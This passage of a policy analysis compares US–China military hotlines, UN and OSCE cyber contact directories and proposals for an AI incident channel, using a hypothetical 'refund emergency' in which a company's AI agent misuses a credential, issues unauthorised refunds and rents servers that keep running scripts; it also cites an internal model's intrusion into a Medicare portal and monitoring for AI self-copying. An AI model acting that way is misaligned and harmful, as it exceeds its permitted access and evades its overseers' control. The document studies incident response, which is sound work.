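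The other explanation is that Beijing thinks reliable hotlines would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China more often, because accidents would be easier to defuse. These operations cause many of the dangerous encounters, and Beijing wants them to stop. Freeman and McFarland compare the hotlines to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. Chinese leaders would rather deal with what they regard as the root cause, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests".

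Chinese scholars add reasons based on military power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were evenly matched, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassurance. Freeman and McFarland cite both. Other Chinese experts are more favourable to crisis channels. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a model, according to Ruhl. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times in November that better hotlines would help keep the peace. Song spoke to the state newspaper the day after Xi called for more communication, so his remark is weak evidence of how officers would behave when the leadership was angry.

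The events don't all support the same explanation. China's belief that hotlines protect American risk-taking accounts well for its silence during Pelosi's visit. It also fits the successful call in 2020, which offered China safety from an attack it feared rather than protecting an American operation. It fits the balloon incident less well, because the craft that had entered foreign airspace was Chinese. The ministry's complaint about the "atmosphere" in that case sounds more like the withdrawal of a favour. The 12-hour delay in 2001 looks most like officials waiting for permission. These motives can easily coexist, and a hotline designed to deal with only one of them would probably fail in some crises.

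Supporters of the maritime meetings say that regular talks among officers reduce misunderstanding even if the hotlines fail. This is plausible, since a commander who has heard the other side explain a manoeuvre is less likely to mistake it for an attack. It is hard to prove because the details are confidential and the public summaries do not give the number of dangerous encounters before and after the meetings. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, reports the criticisms that the arrangement is non-binding and that political conditions can interrupt it. The 2022 suspension supports the second criticism.

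AI incidents would change some of these incentives. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would be roughly where it was in October 2020, worried about American intentions and keen to have them explained. A break-in at an American bank by a Chinese agent would be more like the balloon incident, because Chinese officials would be the ones facing accusations, perhaps before they knew the facts, and they might well stay silent. Beijing could also raise a new version of the seatbelt objection if it came to think that a hotline let American companies release risky agents and apologise afterwards.

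### Ruhl's AI incidents hotline

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, less than three weeks after the Geneva talks. It would cover both civilian and military systems. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

Ruhl borrows from two Cold War agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because diplomatic messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger. In 1971 the two governments agreed to use the hotline to report accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn each other of some missile launches. An American–Chinese version could cover AI accidents, large training runs and the deployment of new military AI systems.

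He imagines two emergencies. In the first, an American autonomous vessel or aircraft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese that the craft's behaviour is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI model in a third country is buying up assets on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have only minutes to respond together.

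The accident reports are the most practical part of the plan. Advance notice of training runs would be much harder to negotiate, because it would reveal what private companies were building and how far along they were. Using the existing lines would save time, but the defence link has a 24-hour reply rule and connects ministries that would know little about a fault in a payment agent. A separate AI line would also be more likely to stay open when China suspends military talks. China might still suspend it, since in August 2022 Beijing also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs.

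Ruhl admits that China has ignored hotlines, most obviously after the balloon incident, but argues that this is a reason to practise using them more. The US–Soviet line became useful partly because both governments formed the habit of answering. But they formed it after coming close to nuclear war, and the record since 1998 does not show that new American–Chinese lines create the same habit on their own. Ruhl also points out that most crisis communication is classified. Successful calls may have stayed secret while American officials complained publicly about refused ones, so the true record could be better than the table suggests.

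### What a better format could change

The choice of format can help most when the officer answering lacks authority. Ruhl has suggested a text-based line on which an officer could confirm receipt of a message without formally replying to it, and Freeman and McFarland think this would suit the Chinese system. The officer would not have to hold a conversation, interpret anything or commit the state, and the leadership could approve the confirmation in advance. Text also gives both sides time to translate carefully, which is one reason the first US–Soviet hotline carried written messages.

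Staffing the line with technical officials could make governments less tempted to suspend it, because few people would notice, whereas cancelling a minister's visit attracts publicity. Freeman and McFarland recall that American and Chinese diplomats kept up low-profile talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, despite repeated American nuclear threats. The talks were reportedly little more than organised shouting at times, but they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland also suggest attaching a non-political coordinator to the US National Security Council, who would stay when presidents changed.

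The sides should also move the review of failed calls out of any forum likely to close because of a dispute. The duty officers themselves could exchange a short monthly record of which messages arrived and how long each answer took.

Choosing different participants cannot make a leader willing to talk. The Americans who called in 1999, 2022 and 2023 had ample authority and, as far as is known, working equipment. Lower-ranking staff, better software or a shorter deadline might have produced a confirmation of receipt, but probably not a political assurance.

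The sender can prepare for silence by putting everything useful in the first message. In the refund emergency, A could send B the addresses of the rented servers without waiting for anyone to accept a call. B's analysts could block the servers even if their leaders had forbidden any reply. The two governments could also agree beforehand not to treat an unanswered message as evidence of an attack. American officials in particular would need that rule, because Chinese officials have often stayed silent in a crisis when no attack was coming.

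## Cyber incident contact directories and their drills

Evidence about the US–China military hotlines comes mostly from a handful of crises, while evidence about cyber incident contacts comes from regular drills. Twice a year, the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) send test messages to the officials whom governments have named as contacts, then count the replies. Both organisations include states that accuse each other of hacking.

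### How the UN directory works

A group of government experts proposed a UN directory of cyber incident contacts in 2015. Member states agreed to create one in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) lists the United States and China among the countries that hesitated at first. Early objections concerned the UN's budget and capacity, overlap with existing networks, and sovereignty.

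A government can name a diplomatic contact, who deals with the political side of an incident, and a technical contact. The technical contact should come from an office such as the national computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps organisations deal with attacks on their networks. Pleil (2025) reports in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that most members have named both contacts and some only one.

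The directory is a password-protected list and does not carry messages about incidents. An official who needs help looks up a counterpart, then calls or emails. Under the agreed procedure, the official should:

- give a name and employer;
- describe the incident in as much detail as possible;
- ask for any further information needed and say how urgent it is;
- propose a channel for the rest of the conversation, and name the agency that will handle the incident from then on.

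The person who receives the enquiry should answer immediately if possible, or else promise to look into it and estimate when an answer will come. Officials in B needed almost exactly this at hour 0 of the refund emergency. But the procedure is voluntary, and the draft rules circulated by the OEWG (2023), the UN working group behind the directory, let each state decide how to respond.

Governments have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the directory, circulated an example in 2025. Delegates were still discussing it in July 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Thailand's delegate wanted the form to show how urgent and confidential a message was. Russia's delegate thought the example could work for diplomats but that technical contacts needed precise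 technical data.

By then 125 of the UN's 193 members had joined the directory, according to the Russian delegate. Russia, which proposed it, has used it to send requests to other governments. The published totals do not name the members, so they do not show whether the United States and China have joined. Even governments that support the directory may not use it much. The EU sees it as a tool for states that have no other way to reach each other and does not want it to replace existing contacts, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026).

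### What the UN's tests found

UNODA ran its first two communication checks on 10 June and 10 December 2024, emailing every contact and asking for confirmation within 48 hours. In December the directory listed 281 people from 112 states. A UNODA official told delegates that 179 of them (64 per cent) replied on time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply, but did not account for the other 13, according to Digital Watch's record of the meeting, *Agenda item 5* (2025). Pleil puts the response rate for both 2024 tests at 60 to 70 per cent.

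The results look better when counted by state. Every contact replied in 46 of the 112 states, some replied in another 46, and none replied in the remaining 20. A caller who tried everyone on the list would therefore have reached somebody in 92 states, which is a good argument for naming several contacts.

A reply that meets the deadline could still come far too late for a fast-moving incident, as with the 24-hour rule on the US–China defence link. A holiday is a useful time to test an emergency contact, though the UNODA official apologised for holding the December test so close to Christmas.

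UNODA told each country's mission in New York about missed replies so that governments could correct their entries. The numbers do not show whether an official who failed to reply had changed jobs, ignored the email or never seen it. UNODA asked contacts to save its address to keep future test emails out of their junk folders.

UNODA ran the first simulation exercise online in March 2025, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the International Telecommunication Union. Each state could send two people. Participants played either diplomatic or technical contacts and messaged one another to gather facts about an invented incident. The organisers planned four three-hour sessions, on 10, 11, 17 and 18 March, two for the Americas, Europe and Africa and two for Asia and the Pacific. Each participant was to attend one, so an American and a Chinese official who followed the timetable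 would not have practised together. The exercise was in English only, because the organisers lacked the money and logistics for other languages.

At the July 2026 meeting, the Russian delegate complained of "dead contacts", of people without authority to cooperate and of technical contacts who were not always available. The delegate also said that some governments, particularly those that accused other states of cyberattacks, ignored Russian requests for political reasons. Russia promotes the directory as an alternative to such accusations. A government that has publicly blamed Russia for an attack may suspect Russia of requesting technical details to learn how the attackers were traced.

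Australia's delegate warned members, without naming any country, not to overwhelm each other's contacts with requests or create unreasonable expectations of a response. Vanuatu's delegate said small governments often use the same few officials for the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network and several regional channels. A missing reply could therefore be a snub, or the only person on duty could be busy. To avoid this confusion, a member could set up an automatic receipt that gives the hours when someone will read the message.

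### The OSCE's older network

The OSCE has 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia but not China. They agreed in 2013 to name contacts for cyber incidents. Pleil found that about 60 per cent had done so by 2015 and that all but one have today. The technical contacts typically work in CERTs and the policy contacts in foreign ministries.

| | UN directory | OSCE network |
|---|---|---|
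| Start | Opened in May 2024 | Agreed in 2013 |
| States with contacts | 125 of 193 | All but one of 57 |
| Communication checks | Twice a year since 2024 | Twice a year since 2016 |
| Time allowed | 48 hours | 24 hours to confirm contact details, 48 hours for an invented incident |
| Response | 60–70% in 2024 | Good, according to Pleil, who gives no percentage |
| Standard message forms | Under discussion | Nine |
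| Its own secure channel | No | Yes, open to cyber messages since 2017 |

The OSCE's harder checks are closer to a real emergency than a request to confirm receipt. Contacts receive an invented cross-border incident and must handle it using the standard forms, which often means consulting other agencies at home. OSCE staff report the results to members without identifying countries. This probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how quickly the United States or Russia responds.

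The contacts have also met every year since 2019. According to the OSCE, its cyber security officer, Szilvia Tóth, called the network "a living community of cyber practitioners" at one of these meetings. Members have used the network during real incidents. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an attack, and the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on an IT company that serves local governments.

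In each of these cases, a government asked for help or passed on a warning. No government had to explain an attack coming from its own territory, as state A would have to in the refund emergency. The OSCE does not track how members use the list, so more difficult exchanges may have taken place in private. But the OSCE's own project page, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, describes the network as having "significant untapped potential", even though nearly every state has named a contact.

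### The US–Russia links of 2013

Three years before the OSCE's first check, Washington and Moscow set up cyber links of their own. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three, each for different people:

- **The national CERTs** would exchange technical information, such as traces of malicious software that seemed to come from the other country.
- **The nuclear risk reduction centres**, which already had staff on duty around the clock, would carry formal enquiries and notices about serious cyber incidents.
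- **Two senior officials**, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, would have a direct line for managing a crisis.

Under the arrangement, each side could send a suspicious file to engineers, an urgent notice to duty officers and a political question to someone close to the president, so no single contact needed technical knowledge, political authority and night-time availability.

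The one well-documented use was a warning that the Obama administration sent to Moscow through the nuclear centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), the message seems to have gone by email, although American newspapers called the link the "red phone". The White House later confirmed that the message concerned malicious activity against state election systems, according to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog. NBC Philadelphia published part of the text: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The administration added that it would hold Russia to those standards.

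The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply in substance until after the election, when it denied the accusation. The link therefore delivered the warning in a form Russia knew was official and gave the United States confirmation that it had arrived.

The message's effect is much harder to establish. In *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity*, Obama (2016) announced measures against Russia on 29 December after "repeated private and public warnings". The measures included sanctions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016). The October message was one of several warnings, so nobody can isolate its effect. It may have discouraged further interference in the last week of the campaign, but it did not produce an admission or settle the dispute.

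According to officials cited by The Independent, the administration had never used the cyber channel before. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO forces, called using it "a dramatic step". That drama suited a threat, but it would be harmful if state A wanted to tell state B that a company's AI agent had malfunctioned, because B's leaders might take the use of the line itself as a sign of something worse. Regular minor notices would make such a message seem more ordinary.

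### The US–China cyber hotline

The United States and China agreed on a cyber hotline during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, as part of a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security chaired the dialogue for the United States. China's ministries of public security, state security and justice took part, along with its internet regulator, according to the agreed text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone*. Many of these participants ran investigations, so they could order a search for evidence themselves, while a foreign ministry would have had to request one.

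After the dialogue's first meeting in December 2015, the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) said its main purpose was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The hotline would let officials up to ministerial rank discuss important and urgent cases, according to *Key consensus reached on cybercrimes* (Chen, 2015).

The US-China cyber hotline took more than 14 months to set up. At their second meeting, in June 2016, the two sides agreed on its scope and procedures and decided to test it before September, according to the official summary held by the National Security Archive. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* noted that officials listed creating temporary email addresses as a key achievement of the talks. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* reported that the hotline opened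 at the third meeting, in December 2016.

Loretta Lynch, Jeh Johnson and the Chinese state councillor Guo Shengkun chaired both the first and third meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). That continuity probably helped, but Lynch and Johnson left office with the Obama administration about six weeks after the hotline opened. No emergency use of the hotline is publicly known. If the AI incident channel takes as long to set up as the hotline did, it will open in about December 2027.

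### What drills reveal

Drills most often reveal that a contact's details are out of date. UNIDIR (2023) studied existing directories before the UN opened its own. It found that only a few directories ran communication checks, and it advised directory managers to ask for updates regularly.

The results of a contact test also depend on whether organisers use email or telephone. Since 2008 the World Health Organization has run an almost annual exercise for the officials in the Western Pacific who report disease outbreaks. *Exercise Crystal*, an analysis of the results up to 2024, found that the exercise reached an average of 99 per cent of national contacts by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. UNODA's checks use email, so if cyber contacts are like health contacts, many who pass would be hard to reach by phone. Those running an AI incident line should test both, preferably at night.

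Language causes misunderstandings even when both sides speak English well. Under Serbia's leadership, the OSCE has compiled more than 2,000 cyber terms from its members' documents. The organisers had hoped to produce agreed definitions but have dropped that goal. Pleil notes that such terms often reflect political disagreements, which is why agreeing on definitions is so hard. A drill can show which words are misunderstood, and the participants can then replace them with specific facts, such as "the last request arrived at 02.14" instead of "the incident is contained".

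**Internal clearance** takes longer to test. An official can confirm receipt alone but may need several agencies' permission to release a fact. Organisers should therefore time the acknowledgement and the answer separately. If a contact acknowledges a message in ten minutes but answers nine hours later, a list of facts cleared in advance might shorten the delay, but a new telephone will not.

An exercise in Geneva on 6 May 2026 put technical staff and leaders in separate groups, which is a good way to find such delays. UNICC, the UN's computing centre, gave them a fast-moving crisis in which malicious activity was hard to tell from legitimate behaviour (UNICC, 2026). The participants came from the UN system and other international organisations, so they did not have to decide what to tell a rival government. American and Chinese officials could use the same format, with a technical group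 and a leadership group in each country.

Drills cannot show whether a state will tell the truth about its own operation, because the organisers invent the incident and nobody has a real secret to protect. The link worked when Russia sent its denial in 2016, and further practice might have sped up that denial without making it more believable.

Drills also provide little evidence of whether governments will want to talk. Argentina's delegate argued in July 2026 that periodic tests of the UN directory are not enough, because states must also gain the confidence to use it when needed. Tonga's delegate said existing relationships had brought rapid help after a 2025 attack on the country's health system. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later jointly and publicly attributed the attack. Tonga already trusted those two governments, whereas rivals would rely much more on the procedure.

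### Which technical contacts an AI incident needs

A CERT's staff know how to trace an intruder's servers, identify malicious software and warn other possible victims. In the refund emergency, those skills would help with the rented servers. But the staff would find no malicious software in the agent's first transfers, because the agent used a working credential to issue what looked like ordinary refunds. They would need the developer's records to explain those transfers.

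Some AI emergencies might not involve a break-in. A trading agent could disrupt a foreign market through an account it was authorized to use, or a model could give people in several countries dangerous instructions for making a pathogen. A CERT would have little to contribute in either case. The technical contact would need to reach the developer and an evaluator, plus a financial regulator in the first case or a biosecurity specialist in the second.

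Cyber and AI incidents overlap most in the first hours of a network attack, when officials do not yet know whether a person or an AI agent is responsible. They would naturally call the cyber contact. If AI incidents had a separate line, the victim would have to diagnose the problem before knowing whom to call. It would be better for each country's cyber desk and AI line to share a duty officer, or at least be able to transfer calls. The duty officer could start tracing the traffic while an AI specialist contacted the likely developers.

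Adding company staff is more sensitive. Dominioni notes that some delegates suggested dedicated private-sector contacts during the UN negotiations, and that China and the United States were among the states that reacted cautiously. Company contacts matter less for ordinary cyber incidents than for AI incidents, since a CERT can often investigate the victim's network itself. In an AI incident, an official contact could call on company engineers without listing them in a directory that foreign governments can read.

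The two governments would then have to test the link between the duty officer and the engineer. One government could ask the other's duty officer, without warning, whether a harmless test agent was still running. The officer would have to get the answer from the developer's engineer before replying. This would measure how long it takes to get information from a company to the other government, which a request to confirm receipt cannot do.

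## A proposed US–China working group with named contacts and rehearsed procedures

Before one government can test the link between the other's duty officer and a company engineer, the two governments have to agree on the rules. Someone also has to schedule the test and fix whatever fails. A standing working group could do this. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren recommend such a group, called AIRID, which would adapt the format of the two countries' military maritime agreement.

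### What the working group would do

AIRID would have four functions:

- **Shared definitions** of AI risks and incidents, including agreed categories.
- **Routine information sharing** about risks, incidents and each country's own AI rules.
- **Notification procedures** for telling the other government about an incident.
- **Consultation and review** after an incident.

Chinese experts have also called for shared categories. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the long-standing dialogue with Brookings, suggests borrowing three from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The refund agent would count as a malfunction, but officials in B could not know that at hour 0, because a criminal gang or an attack by A could look the same. These categories would be more useful in the review than in the first call, when officials need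 words for what they can see, such as "payments are failing" and "the traffic comes from your territory".

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would run AIRID. Godek and Elmgren compare these representatives to the leaders of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an Obama-era US–China forum in which the secretaries of state and the treasury led the American side. Copying that arrangement would let Treasury Secretary Bessent keep his role while the State Department took on the daily work.

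Subgroups under the coordinating group would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, from both the military and the civilian side. Each subgroup would have its own lead agencies. The existing defence channels, including the maritime meetings and the defence telephone link, would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone that stops responding near the other side's ships.

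The maritime agreement is a poor guide to two parts of this plan. It provides for meetings but no telephone line, so AIRID's notification procedures would need another model. It also doesn't include companies, because navies own their ships and can order a captain to explain what happened. AI logs belong to companies, so an industry subgroup would at least introduce the people who hold them to the officials who need them. But the company representatives who attend meetings are often policy staff, and the engineer who can stop an agent at night may not know the subgroup exists.

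Before the New York talks, American officials raised the idea of a looser arrangement in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. AIRID would put this information sharing under an official body, giving companies some legal and political protection.

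Godek and Elmgren would introduce AIRID in phases. It would make sense to begin with a staffed line and a one-page list of events to report. A full set of definitions could take years, and the OSCE has given up trying to agree on definitions of cyber terms. The review function could also start early, using the results of drills.

### The earlier version: two civilian hosts

IAPS published a simpler idea after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposed a voluntary line for urgent technical information. Elmgren and Koh, who called their recommendations provisional, wanted both governments to recognise the line formally and use it for routine messages so that it would work in an emergency.

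They also suggested that the State Department lead the American contact office, with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and CAISI is the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. A State Department official could direct the office with a CAISI official as deputy, much as a diplomat directs the nuclear centre with a senior military officer as deputy.

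On the Chinese side, either the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead. Elmgren and Koh think the Cyberspace Administration could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. The agency is both a Party organ and a state body, and they recommend that it take part as a state body.

This pairing does well on two of the three tests because a nuclear-style watch office would be reachable and the deputies would be technically fluent. The pairing's authority is less certain because the trade officials who lead the AI talks would not be in the office, and the Asia Society doubts that China's Foreign Ministry has the rank to direct other agencies. A watch officer would need a way to contact Bessent's and He Lifeng's staffs directly.

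Elmgren worked on both versions of the plan. The earlier one was a line limited to technical information about incidents. AIRID adds regular meetings, discussion of domestic governance, an industry subgroup and a review after each incident. The review and the industry subgroup fill gaps, because mistakes would recur without follow-up and officials cannot explain an agent's actions without the developer's help.

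Including the armed forces is riskier. Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian hosts because they thought political disputes were especially likely to disrupt military institutions. AIRID would put military and civilian participants in the same body, although it would leave ships and aircraft to the defence channels. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. AIRID's four functions and mixed membership would make it hard to keep its scope narrow.

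### A 48-hour form and an older blueprint

The short policy memo *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* contains the most exact rules of any of these designs. A government should report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses of more than $200,000;
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour.

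The report would include a model card (a document describing the model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

In late 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi committed to form a working group on AI. Shortly before the Geneva talks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made recommendations for the group in *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (The Diplomat, 2024). The blueprint has little on procedure but gives clear advice on what to discuss. It says the two sides should move quickly past export controls and human rights to subjects where their interests overlap, such as standards for testing models. They could also agree on what navies should do when a drone stops communicating,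 and explain to each other how they keep humans in control of nuclear launches. CNAS thought writing new standards would require enough technically skilled members in the group, so it expected the group to agree on existing ones instead.

| | Earlier IAPS version | AIRID | 48-hour draft | CNAS blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | For the group to agree | Fixed numbers | None |
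| Deadline | No fixed number of hours | For the group to agree | 48 hours after the incident | None |
| Who holds the phone | Foreign ministries, with CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration | Lead agencies under a coordinating group | Existing secure national contacts | Nobody |
| Role of companies | Supply facts through CAISI or the regulator | Own subgroup | Contain the incident and review reports | Not specified |
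| Duty to report | Voluntary | Procedures to be agreed | Voluntary | None |

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) makes the general point that a reporting scheme is only as good as its definition of a reportable event. The draft's numerical thresholds are easy to apply once officials know the damage, but they produce odd results. An agent that killed one person would not meet the first trigger, while a routine fraud could meet the second.

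The broader IAPS definition would exclude minor frauds, but officials would have to judge what counts as "large-scale". Neither threshold clearly covers the Medicare intrusion, although a rival government would very much want to know about it. The intrusion caused no known injury and needed no urgent large-scale response, so it would fall outside the IAPS definition. Under the draft, it would count only if officials considered it a serious breach of critical infrastructure. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into government or banking networks would include it.

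The draft also counts the 48 hours from the incident, when it should count from discovery. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have passed weeks before OpenAI's security team documented the intrusion. Even counted from discovery, 48 hours is too long to wait for a first warning and too short to prepare a full explanation. AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies. A first notice should therefore leave the cause blank if nobody knows it.

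Domestic deadlines could delay a report further. New York gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. If a developer used all that time, Washington might hear of the incident only after its own 48-hour deadline had passed.

The draft would route information through the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the China AI Safety and Development Association, with an international institute coordinating the system later. The Chinese association has no publicly known power to demand a company's logs. The joint review would also be awkward, because DeepSeek and OpenAI engineers reviewing each other's failures would be studying a competitor's weaknesses. Government evaluators could do the review instead, with less to gain commercially.

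### The refund emergency, hour by hour

Suppose that states A and B have adopted AIRID and that each has a watch office like the one in the earlier IAPS version, with a diplomat in charge and a technical deputy on call. If everybody does their job, the refund emergency might go like this:

| | Hour 0 | Hour 2 | Hour 6 | Hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Bank engineers in B, then B's cyber agency | B's analysts, who suspect an AI agent | B's analysts, who see the transfers continue | Engineers in both countries |
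| Who sends | B's watch office | A's watch office, with the developer's engineer on the line | A's watch office, then A's representative in the coordinating group | The technical subgroups |
| What the message says | Start time, addresses, cause unknown, request for the owner of the machines | Which model, its task, copies running, credential used, time of cut-off | Correction about the leftover scripts, time of takedown, A's leaders did not order this | Joint timeline, other systems entered, errors in earlier messages |
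| Who reads it | A's duty officer and technical deputy | B's technical deputy and the banks' engineers | B's leaders, with the deputy to explain | Members of the technical and industry subgroups |
| Who decides | B's cyber agency, on blocking traffic | The developer, on stopping the agent | B's leaders, on using the armed forces | The coordinating group, on changing the procedure |

It could stall at each of these hours.

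At hour 0, B's officials may not use the AI line at all, because they suspect an attack and have no evidence yet that AI is involved. Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for incidents that are clearly adversarial and attributed to a state. That is reasonable once officials know what happened, but at this point nobody does. The procedure should let either side use the line to ask questions when the cause is unknown. To rehearse this, organisers could give B's duty staff only the banks' error messages, without mentioning AI, then see which line they choose and how long they take.

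A's duty officer may then say nothing for an hour, having nothing to report. All these designs focus on a government that knows about an incident and tells the other, but in this case the victim knows first. An unannounced test call the day before a holiday, about an event A's staff have not heard of, would show whether they can say "we do not know" and promise a time for the next call.

At hour 2, A's duty officer has the developer's name but may not be able to reach its engineer. Even if the engineer answers, the company's lawyers may want to approve what she says, and several agencies in A may want to control the call. If A were the United States, the domestic procedure might be unfinished. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), staff from NIST and CAISI were still outlining the basic questions of AI incident response in May 2026.

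A domestic exercise would expose these delays before a foreign government was involved. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has held one on AI incidents, with more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that the participants looked for better ways to share information and assessed their procedures. A repeat could add a harder task by giving the company's lawyers and the agencies 20 minutes to release five facts to a foreign duty officer.

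At hour 6, the message that the company has stopped the agent turns out to be incomplete. The 48-hour draft would make this mistake more likely, because its form has a field for "containment status" and a hurried official would probably write "contained". It would be safer to have separate fields for what the company has switched off, when it did so, and what it has not yet checked. In this case, the last field would list servers that the agent may have rented.

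The company renting out those servers therefore has to be on A's call list too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that such firms could monitor their machines continuously for signs of an AI system copying itself. That monitoring might not reveal simple scripts, but staff watching for strange activity could find them sooner. Organisers could hide a leftover script in an exercise and see whether A's team declares the incident over too soon.

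A's representative must also assure B that A's leaders did not order the intrusion and are not exploiting it. To say this honestly, the representative needs an answer from A's intelligence services, which may refuse to tell a trade or foreign ministry what they are doing. A tabletop exercise that includes the leader's office and an intelligence official would show how long it takes to approve the assurance. If the intelligence official will not attend, the organisers will know before the exercise starts that the intelligence services' unwillingness to cooperate is an obstacle.

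B might still refuse the call, so the assurance should also go in writing, in the same message as the addresses of the remaining servers.

At hour 24, the review could stall for lack of evidence, because a company that deletes the rented servers to stop the scripts also deletes the record of what they did. In-Q-Tel recommends that organisations write instructions in advance for preserving affected systems and data and for reproducing a failure. In a rehearsal, A's engineers could practise stopping an agent and then, a day later, proving what it did.

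The two sides may also argue about blame. B's banks will want compensation, and the developer's lawyers will resist a shared timeline that a court could use against it. Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution from discussions on the line, which should help officials exchange facts, but a full timeline would show who was at fault even if it assigned no blame. The subgroups could practise with an invented log and note which entries the companies want to remove.

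Under the 48-hour draft, A could say nothing all day and still comply. The payment failures would have met the draft's infrastructure trigger by about hour 1, but the deadline would not have passed until a day after most payments had recovered.

### Objections to sending notices

A state could attack deliberately and then send a notice calling the attack a malfunction. Even an honest notice may not be believed. An official involved in an unofficial US–China dialogue told DefenseScoop (2024) that if a military AI system killed someone from the other side, that side would typically assume the killing was intentional, and that nobody could prove otherwise without having done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand.

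AIRID's routine exchanges could supply some of that groundwork. A government that had explained its developers' testing rules in peacetime could refer to them later. The notice should be limited to facts that the other side can check. ChinaTalk draws a similar lesson from the 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber theft, which depended on judgments of intent that neither government trusted the other to make. Limiting the notice to checkable facts answers the objection for most of what B needs to know, but not for the assurance at hour 6. That assurance is a statement about intent, so B's leaders would have to weigh it against what A did next.

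Governments could also withhold notices, since all the detailed designs make reporting voluntary. A binding duty would be formally stronger, but neither government could inspect the other's laboratories to enforce it. The other side would probably never hear of a near miss inside a laboratory, though an incident that disrupts foreign banks is hard to hide for long.

A government can also fail to send a notice because it does not know about the incident. Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is weak in both countries and that this could cause confusion. They would still set up the line now, because better domestic systems could take too long. That seems right, since a victim's government can use the line to ask questions even when the other government does not yet know about the incident. Meanwhile, domestic reporting rules can help governments learn about incidents. California already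 requires large developers to tell the state about severe incidents involving their models, and the European Union has a rapid reporting rule for providers of high-risk systems, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

A notice could also expose a technical weakness. If it describes how an agent got past a bank's controls, the recipient's spies could try the same method elsewhere. The model card in the 48-hour draft could also reveal too much. A public model's card usually repeats what the developer has published, but the model that entered the Medicare portal was for OpenAI's internal use, and a card would have revealed details of an unreleased system to a rival. A first notice needs only the addresses, times, stolen credentials and a way to reach the engineer. The evaluators can decide later what else is safe to share.

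Foreign intelligence services could try to recruit named contacts, hack their phones or imitate their voices. To reduce this risk, the governments could exchange only the names of the officials who lead the subgroups, whom the other side would meet anyway, and list the watch office by its function and number. Engineers would stay on their own government's private list and give their names when they joined a call. This would make trust harder to build, because American and Soviet scientists came to trust each other by working with the same people for years. The engineers could still meet their counterparts at the regular sessions, with permission from their employer and government.

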